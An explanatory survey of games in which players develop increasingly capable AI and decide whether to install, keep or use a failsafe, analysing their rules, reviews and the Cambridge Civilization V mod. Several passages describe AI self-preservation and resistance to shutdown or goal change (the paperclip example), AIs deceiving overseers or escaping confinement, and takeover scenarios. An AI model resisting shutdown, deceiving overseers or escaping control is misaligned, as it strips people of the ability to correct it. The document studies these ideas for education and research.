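# Games about building superintelligent AI and choosing whether to install a failsafe

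## What these games are and the ideas they use

Some video games, tabletop games and policy exercises put a player in charge of an artificial intelligence that grows more capable during play. Whether and how the AI can be stopped is part of the game. The better-known ones date from 2005 to August 2026. Many are small browser games by hobbyists. A research centre at the University of Cambridge released one, and commercial studios sell several others.

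The AI Launch Game is a dice game for four to eight people that presents the typical decision in a simple form. Its rules appear at the end of the three-part essay *Press Your Luck*. Each player runs a laboratory developing a program that improves programs, including itself. The program has two scores, which both start at 101. Power is how much the program improves whatever it works on in a year, and Safety is how unlikely people are to regret it once it runs without supervision. A year spent on Power squares the Power score and divides the result by 100, so the early gains are tiny (101 becomes 103) and the later ones are enormous.

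Suppose a player's program has reached a Power of 986. Spending another year on Power raises it to 9,730. On the next turn the player rolls a die, and on a one the program launches itself. It then keeps improving with nobody in charge and dictates what the player does. After one more year, its Power is 947,000 and it launches itself on a one, two or three. A year after that, it launches itself whatever the roll.

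An optional rule called Transparency gives players a way to stop such a program. Two thirds of them can vote to audit one laboratory, and everyone who votes for the audit loses that year's research. If the players find a program that has launched in secret, they return it to its unlaunched state and cut its Power. The player at 986 therefore has to weigh a nearly tenfold gain against the chance of catching a runaway program, without knowing whether there is one.

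### Which games count

A game belongs to this group if its rules represent an AI growing more capable, there is or could be a way to stop that AI, and a player makes decisions about that failsafe. The representation can be crude. Messenger AI's *AI CEO*, a browser game, has one gauge for "Model Power" and another for "X-Risk", or existential risk, meaning a danger to humanity's survival. Both gauges are at 5 per cent when the player takes over the company.

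The means of stopping the AI is usually called a failsafe, which is anything that someone sets up beforehand to stop or limit an AI that goes wrong, such as a shutdown switch. The definition of these games says "or could exist" because some designers left the failsafe out, and excluding their games would make failsafes look more common than they are. In *Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2017 phone game, the player heads a company and raises its machine's intelligence level by level. AppUnwrapper's *Artificial Superintelligence* (2017), a long review of the game, mentions no way to switch the machine off.

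*A browser game about AI safety*, by the game's designer, Nick, describes *The Choice Before Us*, in which the player runs a small laboratory until a rival appears. The rival steals resources if the player builds too slowly, and everyone loses if the player builds too fast without attending to safety. Late in the game, a possible AI safety framework comes up, and the player's actions support or oppose it. If it passes, the rival will probably cheat, and a shutdown follows. The player wins by building "Tool AI", systems of limited scope that help people without replacing them.

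*Endgame: Singularity* fits only in part, because the player is the AI. MobyGames' *Endgame* describes the player as a program that has just become sentient and knows that people will terminate it if they notice it. The AI grows by taking over computers and using them for research, and humans can stop it. But the game controls the humans, and the player decides only how to keep them from stopping the AI. Games of this kind are worth including because the player works through the machine's reasons for avoiding shutdown at first hand. The developer of *Heart of the Machine*, a commercial strategy game with an AI as its central character, described this change of viewpoint in Epic Games Store's *Heart of the Machine launch interview*: "We know it's sentient because it's you, the player".

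A shooter with robot enemies doesn't count as one of these games. The player only decides how to shoot the robots. Later levels may bring tougher ones, but nobody in the game is developing them, and nobody chose in advance whether to give them an off switch.

### Superintelligence, alignment and control

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. A superintelligence is far more capable than people in nearly every field. Many of the games start before AGI exists, and superintelligence is the goal, the catastrophe or both.

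Alignment means making an AI's goals match what its makers, or humanity, want. The control problem is how people can keep a machine more capable than themselves from acting against their interests. The two overlap, but a laboratory that failed at alignment might still prevent most harm with strong limits, and one that succeeded might need few limits. *Project Basilisk*, a 2026 browser game about an AI company, has separate rules for each. According to galaxy.click's *all updates for Project Basilisk* (2026), the player balances four measures of alignment and chooses how much autonomy to give the AI, up to complete freedom.

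The worry that a machine could overtake its makers goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, also cited as 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine would design better machines than people can. This would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

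Good's essay opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. His condition is odd, because it makes people rely on the machine itself for instructions on how to restrain it. The rules of the AI Launch Game are based on the opposite assumption, since a program that has launched in secret persuades its own laboratory to help hide the launch.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the passage to a much larger readership in *Superintelligence* (2014). The book introduces Good as the chief statistician of Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team and suggests that he may have been the first to set out the essentials of the scenario. Bostrom added an account of why the machine might not be docile, based on two claims from his 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will*. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal,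 so a very clever machine need not have wise or kind aims. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because these help with almost anything.

Bostrom's best-known illustration is an AI that tries to amass as many paperclips as possible. As the kottke.org post *Universal Paperclips* retells it, the AI puts all its energy into acquiring paperclips and improving itself. It would act to prevent anyone from switching it off, even without a grudge against them, because it would expect fewer paperclips if it stopped running. Most other goals, such as curing patients or proving theorems, would give an AI a similar reason to avoid shutdown, because staying on is useful for nearly any unfinished job. The paperclip AI would also resist a change to its goal, because with a different goal it would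 make fewer paperclips.

Self-preservation is useful for most goals, but not all. A paperclip machine that expects a better paperclip machine to replace it has no reason to preserve itself. In a commentary on Bostrom for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the philosopher John Danaher explains that the need for self-preservation depends heavily on the final goal, whereas the need to keep that goal intact does not, so Bostrom ranks keeping the goal higher. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tested the convergence thesis with decision theory, the formal study of rational choice. He supposed that a machine's desires were picked at random and worked out which kinds of choice rationality would then favour. He found a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and another towards preserving the machine's present desires, among others. The second agrees with Bostrom.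 There is therefore a stronger case that a machine would protect its goals than that it would protect its existence. This complicates the design of a failsafe, because correcting a machine's goals is one of the main things people would want to do after stopping it.

### Arguments in the form of rules

The game scholar Ian Bogost coined the term "procedural rhetoric" for arguments that designers make through a game's rules rather than its words. If each point spent on safety research lowers the danger by a fixed amount, the designer is in effect claiming that more spending makes AI safer. If a shutdown switch never fails, the designer is claiming that AI is easy to control as long as someone remembers to install the switch. Players absorb these claims by acting on them, and may never see them stated.

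The designer of *Project Basilisk* deliberately applied this principle. In the essay *Making and Meeting Moloch*, the designer recalls cutting twelve "core" values down to one, "The mechanics are the message", with a fallback order of meaning, education, balance and fun. *Project Basilisk* is an incremental game, in which players mainly make quantities grow, often automatically. Players of such games want the numbers to rise. Here the numbers represent AI research, and the designer hoped players would begin to ask whether the numbers should rise at all.

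Frank Lantz's *Universal Paperclips*, in which the player is the paperclip machine, appeals to the same appetite. Rhizome's November 2017 essay *Bostrom's Basilisk* quotes late-night texts from a friend absorbed in the game, who wrote that they would soon be able to cure cancer, that their eyes hurt, and that they were about to release some drones.

A designer can build an argument into a rule whether or not the argument is sound. In the AI Launch Game, a program at 9,730 has a one-in-six chance of escaping. The designer set those odds by choosing a six-sided die and a threshold, without measuring anything, so a player who loses to the die learns only what the designer thinks.

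### What the makers want

*Artificial Superintelligence* is a comedy. According to Gamezebo's *Artificial Superintelligence Review*, it opens with an AI the player built destroying the human race, after which the player moves on to a parallel universe and tries again. Every decision is a swipe left or right that changes the goodwill of employees, investors, the government and the internet, and the round ends if any of the four falls to nothing or fills up completely. The maker counts more than 50 endings, and the AI keeps its intelligence level after the player dies. Disasters are frequent, varied and easy to recover from, which suits the comedy. Gamezebo complained that the player can see how large an effect a choice will have but not in which direction, and that some choices made no sense. This matters little in a comedy, but it makes the game a poor guide to cause and effect.

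Games meant to persuade need different rules. One proposal on an online forum was for a game to raise the public's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. The player would be the chief executive of an AI company, raising money, courting politicians and deciding how much to invest in safety. Meanwhile, small warnings would accumulate, such as a chatbot telling someone to hurt themselves or signs that a model had learned to deceive. The game would have dozens of endings, most of them apocalyptic. The proposer wanted players to understand the people who race ahead with AI, and to be frightened enough to act.

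Most of the game's persuasive effect comes from two of the proposed rules. Under the first, if a player opts out or slows investment, competitors overtake the company and the world still ends. The second requires that the game be winnable, because a game that always ended in ruin would teach only despair. The first rule assumes that restraint by a single company does no good, which people seriously dispute. A designer who thought it did some good would write a different rule, and players of that version would presumably come away with a different opinion. Such a game may also be hard to make fun, since one developer who answered the post had built four prototypes of a similar game without succeeding.

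In a teaching game, players need to be able to trace a bad result to the decision that caused it. *AI Lab* is a browser game by mmilovanovic87, a professor of AI and machine learning, who promises safety concepts as "actual mechanics, not flavor text". According to its forum announcement, the game aims to make the trade-off between capability and safety "feel real", including the temptation to cut corners. It introduces its material in phases. The first covers overfitting (when a model has learned its examples too closely to cope with new ones), the scaling of computing power, and an alignment value that decays over time, reducing revenue as it falls. Rival laboratories and regulators appear in the next phase, so that beginners don't meet everything at once.

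*Project Basilisk* lost players by putting the lesson before the fun. Nearly two thirds of those who started the early version left within five minutes, and fewer than 1 per cent had finished it after a day. The designer added a tutorial, and players who went through it completed the game at four times the rate of those who did not, although people willing to sit through a tutorial were probably keener to begin with. The designer considered softening the conflict between speed and safety to keep more players, but decided against it because the game was meant to teach that conflict.

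Researchers need rules they can vary. The AI Launch Game includes a set of optional rules, and its author suggests changing one factor at a time, such as how easily players can inspect and shut down a runaway program, to see how the best strategy shifts. Playing the basic version has already shown that academic laboratories have no motive to invest in Safety until just before Power becomes dangerous. The Cambridge modification of the strategy game *Civilization V* was also meant for research. Shahar Avin, who managed it, told MIT Technology Review's *A game of Civilization may help people understand AI's existential threat* that his team wanted to test its own understanding of the risk and see how players would respond. He also wanted to reach the public, and CSER's announcement, *Civilization V video game mod superintelligent AI*, quotes him on games as a way to deliver "a complex message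 to a wide audience". These two aims conflict, because if the rules teach players that neglecting safety ends in disaster, their later investment in safety is weak evidence of what they believed beforehand.

### The main games from 2005 to 2026

*Endgame: Singularity* dates from 2005. Its author wrote it that August for the first PyWeek, a week-long contest to make a complete game in the programming language Python, and released it in September. Version 1.00 followed in July 2020. TouchArcade gave 11 May as the planned launch date of *Artificial Superintelligence*. The 2023 date for *Rogue AI Simulator* is the year it was announced. *Malaysian Developer's Latest Game* (Betsche, 2023), which reported the announcement, describes the player as a mad scientist, but MobyGames' *Rogue AI Simulator* describes the player as pretending to obey the humans, which is the AI's role. The date for *Heart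 of the Machine* is the year of its *PC Gamer* review, *Artificial Imperium* (Hafer, 2026).

*CTRL+CMD* (Santos, Locsin and colleagues, 2024) describes a game made for a contest on the risks of superintelligence. Bleeding Cool's *Ctrl Alt Deal Confirmed For Release In Two Weeks* (2025) traces *Ctrl Alt Deal* to Eliezer Yudkowsky's "gatekeeper" experiment, in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to talk another into letting it out. The date of *Feed the AI* comes from Vaporlens' *Info about FEED THE AI*. "None described" in the table means that the makers' and reviewers' accounts mention no way to stop the AI, though the game may contain one.

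| Year | Game | Player's role | Means of stopping the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | *Endgame: Singularity* | A newly sentient AI | People terminate the AI if they discover it |
| 2017 | *Artificial Superintelligence* | Head of an AI company | None described |
| 2017 | *Universal Paperclips* | An AI that makes paperclips | None described |
| 2018 | Superintelligence modification of *Civilization V* | Leader of a civilisation | Safety research, which can prevent a rogue superintelligence |
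| 2020s | *Intelligence Rising* | Participant in a role-play about AI futures | Whatever the players attempt and the facilitator, who runs the exercise, allows |
| 2023 | *Rogue AI Simulator* | An AI that works for humans | A defensive response once the humans grow suspicious |
| 2024 | *CTRL+CMD* | Technology leader who directs AI research | None described |
| 2025 | *Ctrl Alt Deal* | An AI trying to escape the company that built it | Confinement inside the company |
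| About 2025 | *The Choice Before Us* | Head of a small AI laboratory | A safety framework that can shut down the rival |
| 2026 | *Project Basilisk* | Chief executive of an AI laboratory | Limits on the AI's autonomy; research moratoriums |
| 2026 | *Heart of the Machine* | A newly sentient AGI | None described |
| 2026 | *Feed the AI* | Trainer who shapes an AI as protector, rational or tyrant | None described |

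None of the games in the table gives the player a plain off switch. The closest is a short, undated browser story by wyattchou, in which the player is the lead technician on an AI system and the only person to notice that it has begun to question its commands and make its own decisions. The player can choose to control it, trust it, or shut it down before it spreads out of reach.

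## How the rules represent the growth of AI and its danger

The browser story about the lead technician begins at the crisis. Most games that put the player in charge of a laboratory or a country start earlier, with an AI that is still weak, and the player's spending makes it dangerous. Several of them use nearly the same rule for this. Money or labour raises the AI's capability, and the danger grows faster as capability rises. Safety work slows that growth, and if the danger reaches a set limit, the game ends in disaster.

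A risk counter tracks the danger from AI. Each turn it rises by (a × C) − (b × S), where C is the amount of AI research under way, S is the amount of safety work, and a and b are numbers that the designer picks. Disaster comes when the counter reaches a limit, L. The values of a, b and L reflect the designer's opinions about AI. For example, a large b means that safety work is very effective, and a large L means that people have plenty of time to do it.

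### The *Civilization V* modification

In *Civilization V*, each player leads a people from prehistory to the space age by founding cities, researching inventions, trading and fighting. In January 2018, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge released a free modification, or mod, made by the developer Shai Shapira, with one version for the standard game and another for the *Brave New World* expansion. Rock, Paper, Shotgun's *The creator of the Civilization V superintelligence mod on AI safety* (2018) explains that the mod's superintelligent AI is a technology that can end the game for every player. The mod does not change the computer-controlled opponents.

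A player can win the ordinary game through science by launching a spaceship to Alpha Centauri. The mod replaces the spaceship with AI research points, which certain buildings generate. According to Rock, Paper, Shotgun's review, *How the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's Civ V mod*, the first civilisation to complete its AI research wins outright. The reviewer thought this was realistic, reasoning that whoever builds a superintelligence first takes everything, unless nobody can control it.

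Players reach the new buildings through the technology tree, in which earlier inventions unlock later ones. Gamepur's *Civilization V Receives ‘Superintelligence’ Technology Mod From University of Cambridge* lists two additions to the tree, "Machine Learning" and "Orthogonality Thesis", the latter named after Bostrom's thesis. Players can also speed up their AI research by building Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, according to The Verge's *An institute studying ‘existential risk’ has made a Civilization mod*.

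Every research centre raises a counter named "AI risk", regardless of its owner or location. If the counter reaches 800, a rogue AI appears somewhere in the world and all players lose at once. Militarised AI, a late invention, strengthens its owner's army but also adds a lot to the counter.

Safety centres slow the counter, but they come much later in the tree than research centres, so for a long stretch players can raise the danger but have no building that lowers it. The Rock, Paper, Shotgun reviewer considered this order accurate, since AI safety advocates often warn of it. Once safety centres are available, players can build them in their own cities or pay for them in city states, which are small neutral powers. Players can also negotiate AI treaties with other civilisations, according to CSER's summary of a talk by Avin, the project's manager.

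Avin told The Verge that investment in AI safety is "in some sense altruistic", and that his team had tried to reproduce this. The shared counter is enough to do so, because a civilisation that builds a safety centre supplies all the resources for it, and its rivals get the same protection without contributing.

Commenters in a MetaFilter discussion, *We have to be twice as careful when talking about difficult topics* (2018), objected to the technology tree. Every people in *Civilization* follows the same tree and never loses an invention, and one commenter traced this to nineteenth-century ideas of progress. The tree also makes superintelligence one more technology to research. Players can choose when to research it, but they can't discover that it is impossible or that it requires something missing from the tree.

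### How many turns the counter leaves

The reviews give the limit of 800 but not how much each building adds to the counter, so every other number in the following example is invented.

Suppose there are ten research centres on the map and the player owns five. Each turn, every centre adds 1 point to the counter and gives its owner 2 research points. The player needs 1,000 research points to win, which takes 100 turns. The counter starts at zero and rises by 10 a turn, so it reaches 800 on turn 80, when everyone loses and the player is still 200 research points short.

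Now suppose that safety centres become available on turn 30, when the counter stands at 300, and that each one cancels 1 point a turn. The time left is the distance to the limit divided by the rise per turn:

turns left = (800 − 300) ÷ (10 − number of safety centres)

With two safety centres, the counter rises by 8 a turn and reaches the limit on turn 93. With three, it rises by 7 a turn and is at 790 on turn 100, when the player wins. A player who knows the limit will therefore build exactly three, because a fourth would use resources without affecting the outcome. A fourth is useful only if the player also wants militarised AI. If that added 50 points, the player would need four centres to stay under the limit.

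The later the safety technology arrives, the more safety centres the player needs. If the centres arrived on turn 50 instead of turn 30, the player would need five.

Under this rule, each safety centre also adds more time than the one before. With 500 points left, the first adds between five and six turns, the ninth adds 250, and the tenth stops the counter for good. In real research, later work often achieves less than earlier work, since people tend to solve the easier problems first. A player who learned from the counter would expect the last part of the safety work to be the most rewarding, although it may well be the hardest.

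### What Avin wanted and what the reviewer found

Avin told The Verge that the centre also hoped to interest people with the right skills and enlarge the field of AI safety. Another aim, according to the CSER talk summary, was to make catastrophic AI risk concrete by putting people in a situation where they could understand both the dangers and the possible solutions. A closed group of testers gave mixed responses, which according to the summary was partly because abstract concepts are hard to make concrete.

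While playing, Avin was surprised at how hard it became for a player stuck between two aggressive civilisations to manage AI risk, because the wars used up resources. He compared this with climate change, another problem that needs international cooperation.

The Rock, Paper, Shotgun reviewer had the opposite experience. Playing on "prince" difficulty, the reviewer got so far ahead of the neighbours that militarised AI had no appeal. The reviewer also felt no pressure to build an unsafe number of research centres, because they could wait for safety centres. The reviewer concluded that the mod could have been accurate but wasn't in practice, and blamed much of this on the difficulty setting.

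This was one person's game, and it exposed a fault in the opponents more than in the counter. A real laboratory with a very large lead could also wait for better safety methods. The rule gets that right, but the computer-controlled rivals were too weak to make the lead uncertain. Human rivals may put more pressure on the leader. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024), which draws on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games of the *Intelligence Rising* role-play, lists the destabilising effect of AI races among its main findings. Starting the mod late might also help, because one civilisation would have less time to get far ahead of the others. PC Gamer's *University of Cambridge launches Civ 5 superintelligence mod* advised players to begin in the modern era because the changes affect only the late game.

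The late timing also made the mod less entertaining. The reviewer thought the last part of *Civilization* was by far its weakest, and all the new material is there. Gizmodo Australia agreed that the end of the game can become a chore but guessed that the mod might improve it.

The reviewer had also expected more explanation of why superintelligence is dangerous. Quotations appear when a player researches the new technologies, and the game's built-in encyclopedia has detailed entries, but the reviewer found those entries only after finishing the game. An "AI adviser" who presented the arguments at the right moments would have helped. Without one, a player can learn from the rules that research centres lead to ruin without learning why a superintelligent machine would cause it. The reviewer worried that such a player might dismiss the danger.

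### The charge of branding

Michael Cook, who built the game-designing AI Angelina, criticised the mod more harshly in a blog post called "Scientific Victory". The Rock, Paper, Shotgun review quotes him as saying it felt "more like a branding activity for the lab" than an attempt to inform the public. In the extracts at the head of the MetaFilter discussion, he says he would have minded less if somebody had made the mod in their spare time, but that the names of CSER and Cambridge give it academic authority. He objected that the rogue AI always arrives unless players prevent it, and thought a fair rule would only give it a chance of arriving. He also objected that the remedy is a safety laboratory, which he assumed the designers had modelled on CSER.

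The charge has some merit, since Avin said openly that he wanted the field to grow, and a centre that studies existential risk benefits when more people take the risk seriously. The reviewer accepted that CSER could gain by exaggerating, at least until people stopped trusting it, but didn't think the mod exaggerated. Avin told MIT Technology Review that he knew the mod could feed fears about AI, but answered that it also shows players how the risk can be reduced.

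In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan makes the same accusation against technology leaders who present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people able to keep it safe. Their conflict of interest is plainer, since they also sell AI. But a game designer's motive doesn't determine whether the rule is right.

Cook's more damaging complaint is about certainty, because under the mod's rule a full counter destroys humanity every time. Even Bostrom, who titled a chapter of *Superintelligence* "Is the default outcome doom?", hesitates to give a firm yes, as the reviewer points out. But Cook went too far when he took the rule to mean that any experiment with AI destroys civilisation. A player can finish before the counter fills, and a little research fills it slowly. With the invented values above, a single research centre would take 800 turns to fill it.

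### Hiding the limit

The reviewer's most serious objection was that the mod shows players exactly when the AI will take over. In reality nobody knows how long the safety work will take or how much time there is, which the reviewer considered the strongest argument for starting early. The player who built three safety centres and won at 790 made the best possible decision, but only because the player knew from the game that 790 was harmless.

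A designer could keep the counter but hide the limit. Suppose the game picks a limit at random before the first turn, with every value between 400 and 1,200 equally likely, and the players know only that range. The average limit is still 800. The table compares this rule with the visible limit, using the same invented values as before and safety centres from turn 30.

| Safety centres | Counter on turn 100, if play lasts that long | Result with a visible limit of 800 | Chance of disaster by turn 100 with a hidden limit |
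|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | Everyone loses on turn 80 | 75 per cent |
| 2 | 860 | Everyone loses on turn 93 | 58 per cent |
| 3 | 790 | The player wins | 49 per cent |
| 5 | 650 | The player wins | 31 per cent |
| 8 | 440 | The player wins | 5 per cent |
| 9 | 370 | The player wins | None |

When the game hides the limit, a player who stops at three safety centres has roughly an even chance of destroying the world. Each extra centre up to the eighth lowers that chance by nearly nine percentage points, and the ninth removes the remaining risk. The player therefore has to decide how much risk to accept, which isn't necessary when the game shows the limit.

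The range still gives players more information than anybody has about real AI. The AI Launch Game has the same limitation, because its players can't predict the die roll but can read the odds in the rules. To represent ignorance properly, a designer would have to hide the range too, but players would then have no basis for choosing five safety centres over eight.

The rules could also use chance to address Cook's point. If the AI turned out to be harmless in half of all games, however high the counter went, the game would better reflect the real disagreement about the danger. But players who built no safety centres would then lose only about 38 per cent of the time, and those who didn't lose might conclude that safety work was a waste of money.

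A hidden limit can also end a long game without warning. The reviewer conceded that this wouldn't be much fun after so many hours of *Civilization*, and asked only that the mod acknowledge the inaccuracy somehow. A commenter in the MetaFilter discussion similarly argued that nobody will play a game 10,000 times to see a rare event. The commenter had never encountered the AI rebellion in the space strategy game *Stellaris*, and guessed that its chance was about one in five. Saved games are also a problem, because a player who loses can return to an earlier turn already knowing the limit, unless the game draws a new one.

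A hidden limit also makes a game worse at teaching, because a player who hits it can't tell a bad decision from bad luck. This is less of a problem in short games, since someone who loses four or five times in an evening can compare the attempts. For a long game, a designer might display the limit as a range and let players spend resources on research that narrows it. In the Cambridge mod, by contrast, players learn how dangerous the AI is without spending anything.

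### Decay in *AI Lab* and a percentage in *AI CEO*

The alignment value in *AI Lab* runs down, whereas the counter in the Cambridge mod fills up. According to the *AI Lab* demo's page, every gain in capability in the game creates alignment risks.

When alignment decays, the player has to keep buying safety work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI loses 1 point of alignment per turn for each level of capability, and that one purchase of safety work restores 10 points. At level 2, one purchase offsets five turns of decay. At level 10, the player needs one every turn to keep alignment from falling. In the mod, by contrast, a player who has built enough safety centres can ignore the counter unless someone adds more research.

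The two games also differ in who is harmed when a player neglects safety. In the mod, any civilisation's research adds to a counter whose penalty falls on all of them, so a selfish player has a reason to leave the safety work to others. In *AI Lab*, a laboratory that neglects safety loses revenue itself, so self-interest alone should make a sensible player careful. This is a reasonable model of faults that customers notice, such as a chatbot's wrong answers, but a poor one of faults they can't see. A machine that behaved well only until it was strong enough to do otherwise would keep earning money until then.

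*AI CEO*, by Messenger AI, shows the danger on an "X-Risk" gauge, which starts at 5 per cent. The opening screen also shows the year 2025, a company worth $1 billion and a "Regulatory Standing" of 50 per cent. The game moves forward a year at a time, and a bar tracks progress to 2045.

The screen doesn't define what the 5 per cent measures, and the possible meanings imply very different levels of danger. If it is the chance of catastrophe over the whole twenty years, the company will probably be fine. If it is a constant yearly chance, the probability of catastrophe within twenty years is about 64 per cent (1 − 0.95^20). It might also be a risk counter like the one in the mod, but with a limit of 100, in which case 5 per cent poses no danger yet.

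If the gauge shows a percentage, players may read it as a forecast, because people also use percentages to estimate the real chance of an AI catastrophe. They are unlikely to read 40 points out of 800 that way, although it equals 5%.

### Whether money can buy safety

In all three games, safety is a quantity that the player can buy, so a player who is rich enough and willing to spend can expect to be safe. In the mod, the player pays for buildings. In *AI Lab*, resources go into keeping alignment up, and in *AI CEO*, the chief executive has to balance profit against a risk gauge.

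The assumption is reasonable because safety researchers need salaries and computers, and a laboratory that employs a hundred of them will probably find more faults than one that employs none. Companies and governments also decide how much to spend on this work, and what they spend is not available for anything else. This competition for resources led to Avin's discovery about the player caught between two aggressive neighbours. A single quantity is also easy for a beginner to act on.

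The mod unrealistically makes all safety work interchangeable. A safety centre in one city cancels the danger from a research centre in any other city, even an enemy's. In reality, a safety method protects only the systems whose makers adopt it, so a laboratory doesn't make its rivals' systems safer if it keeps its methods secret or the rivals ignore them. *Project Basilisk* at least divides alignment into four measures, so a player can't treat it as a single total.

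Some safety work also makes AI more capable. Training a system to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer in some respects and more useful in nearly all, which attracts more investment. A rule representing this effect would make S increase C in the formula at the start of this section, so a player who bought safety would both slow the danger and speed it up. None of the three games is known to include such a rule.

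Money may also achieve nothing until somebody has the right idea. The Rock, Paper, Shotgun review retells an example from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in which an enchanted broom has to fill a cauldron. The broom is 99.9 per cent certain that the cauldron is full, but it keeps using its spare resources to push that figure a little higher because its instruction doesn't specify when to stop. A team that hadn't noticed this fault could double its budget without fixing it.

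Another commenter in the MetaFilter discussion remembered a different rule in *Stellaris*. An empire that relies heavily on artificial workers and denies them citizenship may face a machine uprising, and what the rebels do next depends on how their owners treated them. A safety budget wouldn't remove this danger, because it comes from the empire's policy. The rule shows that a strategy game can make danger depend on conduct as well as spending, but it assumes that machines care how people treat them, and Bostrom's paperclip maker would not.

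Avin later moved towards a format that relies less on fixed formulas. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) lists the mod among interactive fictions, which let the audience explore alternatives but share the weaknesses of novels and films, including a tendency towards extremes. They can also represent only what their makers have the skill and money to build. Avin saw an unmet need for realistic role-playing games about AI, which led him directly to *Intelligence Rising*, where a facilitator can judge a safety plan that the designers had not anticipated.

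## What a failsafe is in a game and when the player chooses it

In the Cambridge mod, players spend on safety to make a disaster less likely, but this spending doesn't help them once the rogue AI appears. A failsafe is meant for that moment and stays idle until then.

### What separates a failsafe from other precautions

Safety research may help a laboratory learn why its AI systems misbehave and build one that doesn't, but it doesn't provide a way to halt a system that misbehaves anyway. So the safety centres in the Cambridge mod are not, strictly speaking, a failsafe.

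Confinement limits an AI from its first day, whether or not it does anything wrong, while a failsafe restricts it only after something has happened. The company in *Ctrl Alt Deal* confines its AI, so it constantly loses some of the work the AI could do. The two kinds of precaution can be similar, since a door that is always shut is confinement but becomes a failsafe if it shuts only when an alarm goes off.

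The Transparency rule of the AI Launch Game combines monitoring, which shows people what an AI is doing, with a failsafe. Players who catch a runaway program in an audit can also stop it. An audit alone would only show them which program was about to rule them, and players with only a switch wouldn't know when to use it.

One of the main lessons Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw from *Intelligence Rising* is that international cooperation is crucial for reducing catastrophic risk. A treaty that kept everyone from building a dangerous AI would be better than a switch for turning it off. But a treaty acts on governments and companies, so it can't by itself stop an AI that is already running. It also has to provide for a shutdown, as the safety framework in *The Choice Before Us* does.

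### Installing, keeping, using and refusing

The earliest decision is whether to install a failsafe before the AI runs. The player knows little at this point because the AI has not yet done anything to show whether it needs one. But engineers can add a switch more easily to a design than to a machine that already controls the power supply.

A player who has installed a failsafe then has to keep it when other people want it gone. The Steam description of *recursion::alignment*, a satirical game about running an AI company, lists pressure from the board, a public backlash and shortages of computer chips, and says that every shortcut compounds. A player in that position would probably cut a failsafe that slows the product down. In *System Shock* (1994), the player controls a hacker who removes the ethical constraints from SHODAN, the AI in charge of a space station, and spends the rest of the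 game fighting it. The player can't refuse to remove them because the plot requires it.

Storytellers usually focus on the decision to use a failsafe in a crisis, which makes the best scene. In wyattchou's browser story, the technician watches a city's central AI, which was built to protect humanity. Shutting it down presumably removes that protection, so the player has a reason to hesitate even after the AI has begun to act on its own.

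The player may also refuse to finish the AI, which makes a failsafe unnecessary. Few games allow this. *A Game About AI*, an incremental game planned for 2026, is about expanding the infrastructure behind AI. Its Steam page says "nothing can stop what you've set in motion", so a player who objects can apparently only stop playing.

A good failsafe makes refusal less likely. Someone who would abandon an AI with a one-in-five chance of disaster may well finish it if the failsafe cuts the chance to one in twenty. If ten laboratories do the same and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95^10), compared with zero if all ten had abandoned their AIs.

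The first three decisions also depend on one another, because installing a switch is worthwhile only if somebody keeps it and uses it. If a switch has an 80 per cent chance of surviving the pressure to remove it, a 50 per cent chance of then being pressed in time, and a 90 per cent chance of working when pressed, it will stop a rogue AI only 36 per cent of the time. A designer who asks the player only whether to install the switch, and then lets it work every time, is treating all three chances as 100 per cent.

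### No switch in *Artificial Superintelligence*

The App Store page for *Artificial Superintelligence*, a phone comedy about running an AI company, mentions no shutdown switch or emergency plan. It describes an ending in which the player's cat enslaves humanity, and an AI that becomes millions of times smarter than all the humans who ever lived combined.

The press kit, named after CARROT, the AI character who stars in the maker's apps, doesn't mention a failsafe either. A failsafe would easily fit the game's format, since the player could swipe left to install it or right to save the money. One of the game's thousands of choices may well involve turning the machine off, but that would be a single event the player couldn't plan around.

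The player knows what is at stake from the opening scene, in which CARROT destroys the world, but failure has little consequence after that. The AI's intelligence level and some of the objects that help to improve it carry over to the next universe, according to MacStories' *Game Day*. The player loses any unfinished progress towards the next level. NDTV complained about how long each new session took to load, and that wait may be the game's largest penalty for failure.

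Refusing to build the AI isn't much of an option either. NDTV found no real goal in the game apart from a short list of achievements and slowly raising CARROT's intelligence, so a player who refused would have little to do.

The player's incentive changes once the AI reaches its final level. According to AppUnwrapper, the player then tries to last as many days as possible without ending the world, and a leaderboard records the result. A failsafe would be valuable at this stage. If each day carried a 2 per cent chance of ending the world, an average run would last 50 days, and a failsafe that halved the chance would double that to 100. Earlier in the game, when the player's main task is to raise the AI's intelligence, the same failsafe would help only by preventing interruptions.

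### When to pull the switch in *AI Guardians*

In Nell Watson's *AI Guardians*, the player operates the switch as part of a job. The game is a visual novel, a story told through pictures and dialogue choices. Watson, an AI ethicist, made it with Studio Phanteke and EURAIO for use in teaching. The player works through eight careers in and around a fictional company named Happy Appcidents. As a Safety Wrangler, the player audits an AI that has learned to deceive and decides when to "pull the switch".

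The game separates several precautions that other games combine. Players review logs as a form of monitoring, test corrigibility (an AI's readiness to accept correction or shutdown), and try to align the company's AI by writing the moral rules it follows. The switch is for use when these precautions have failed.

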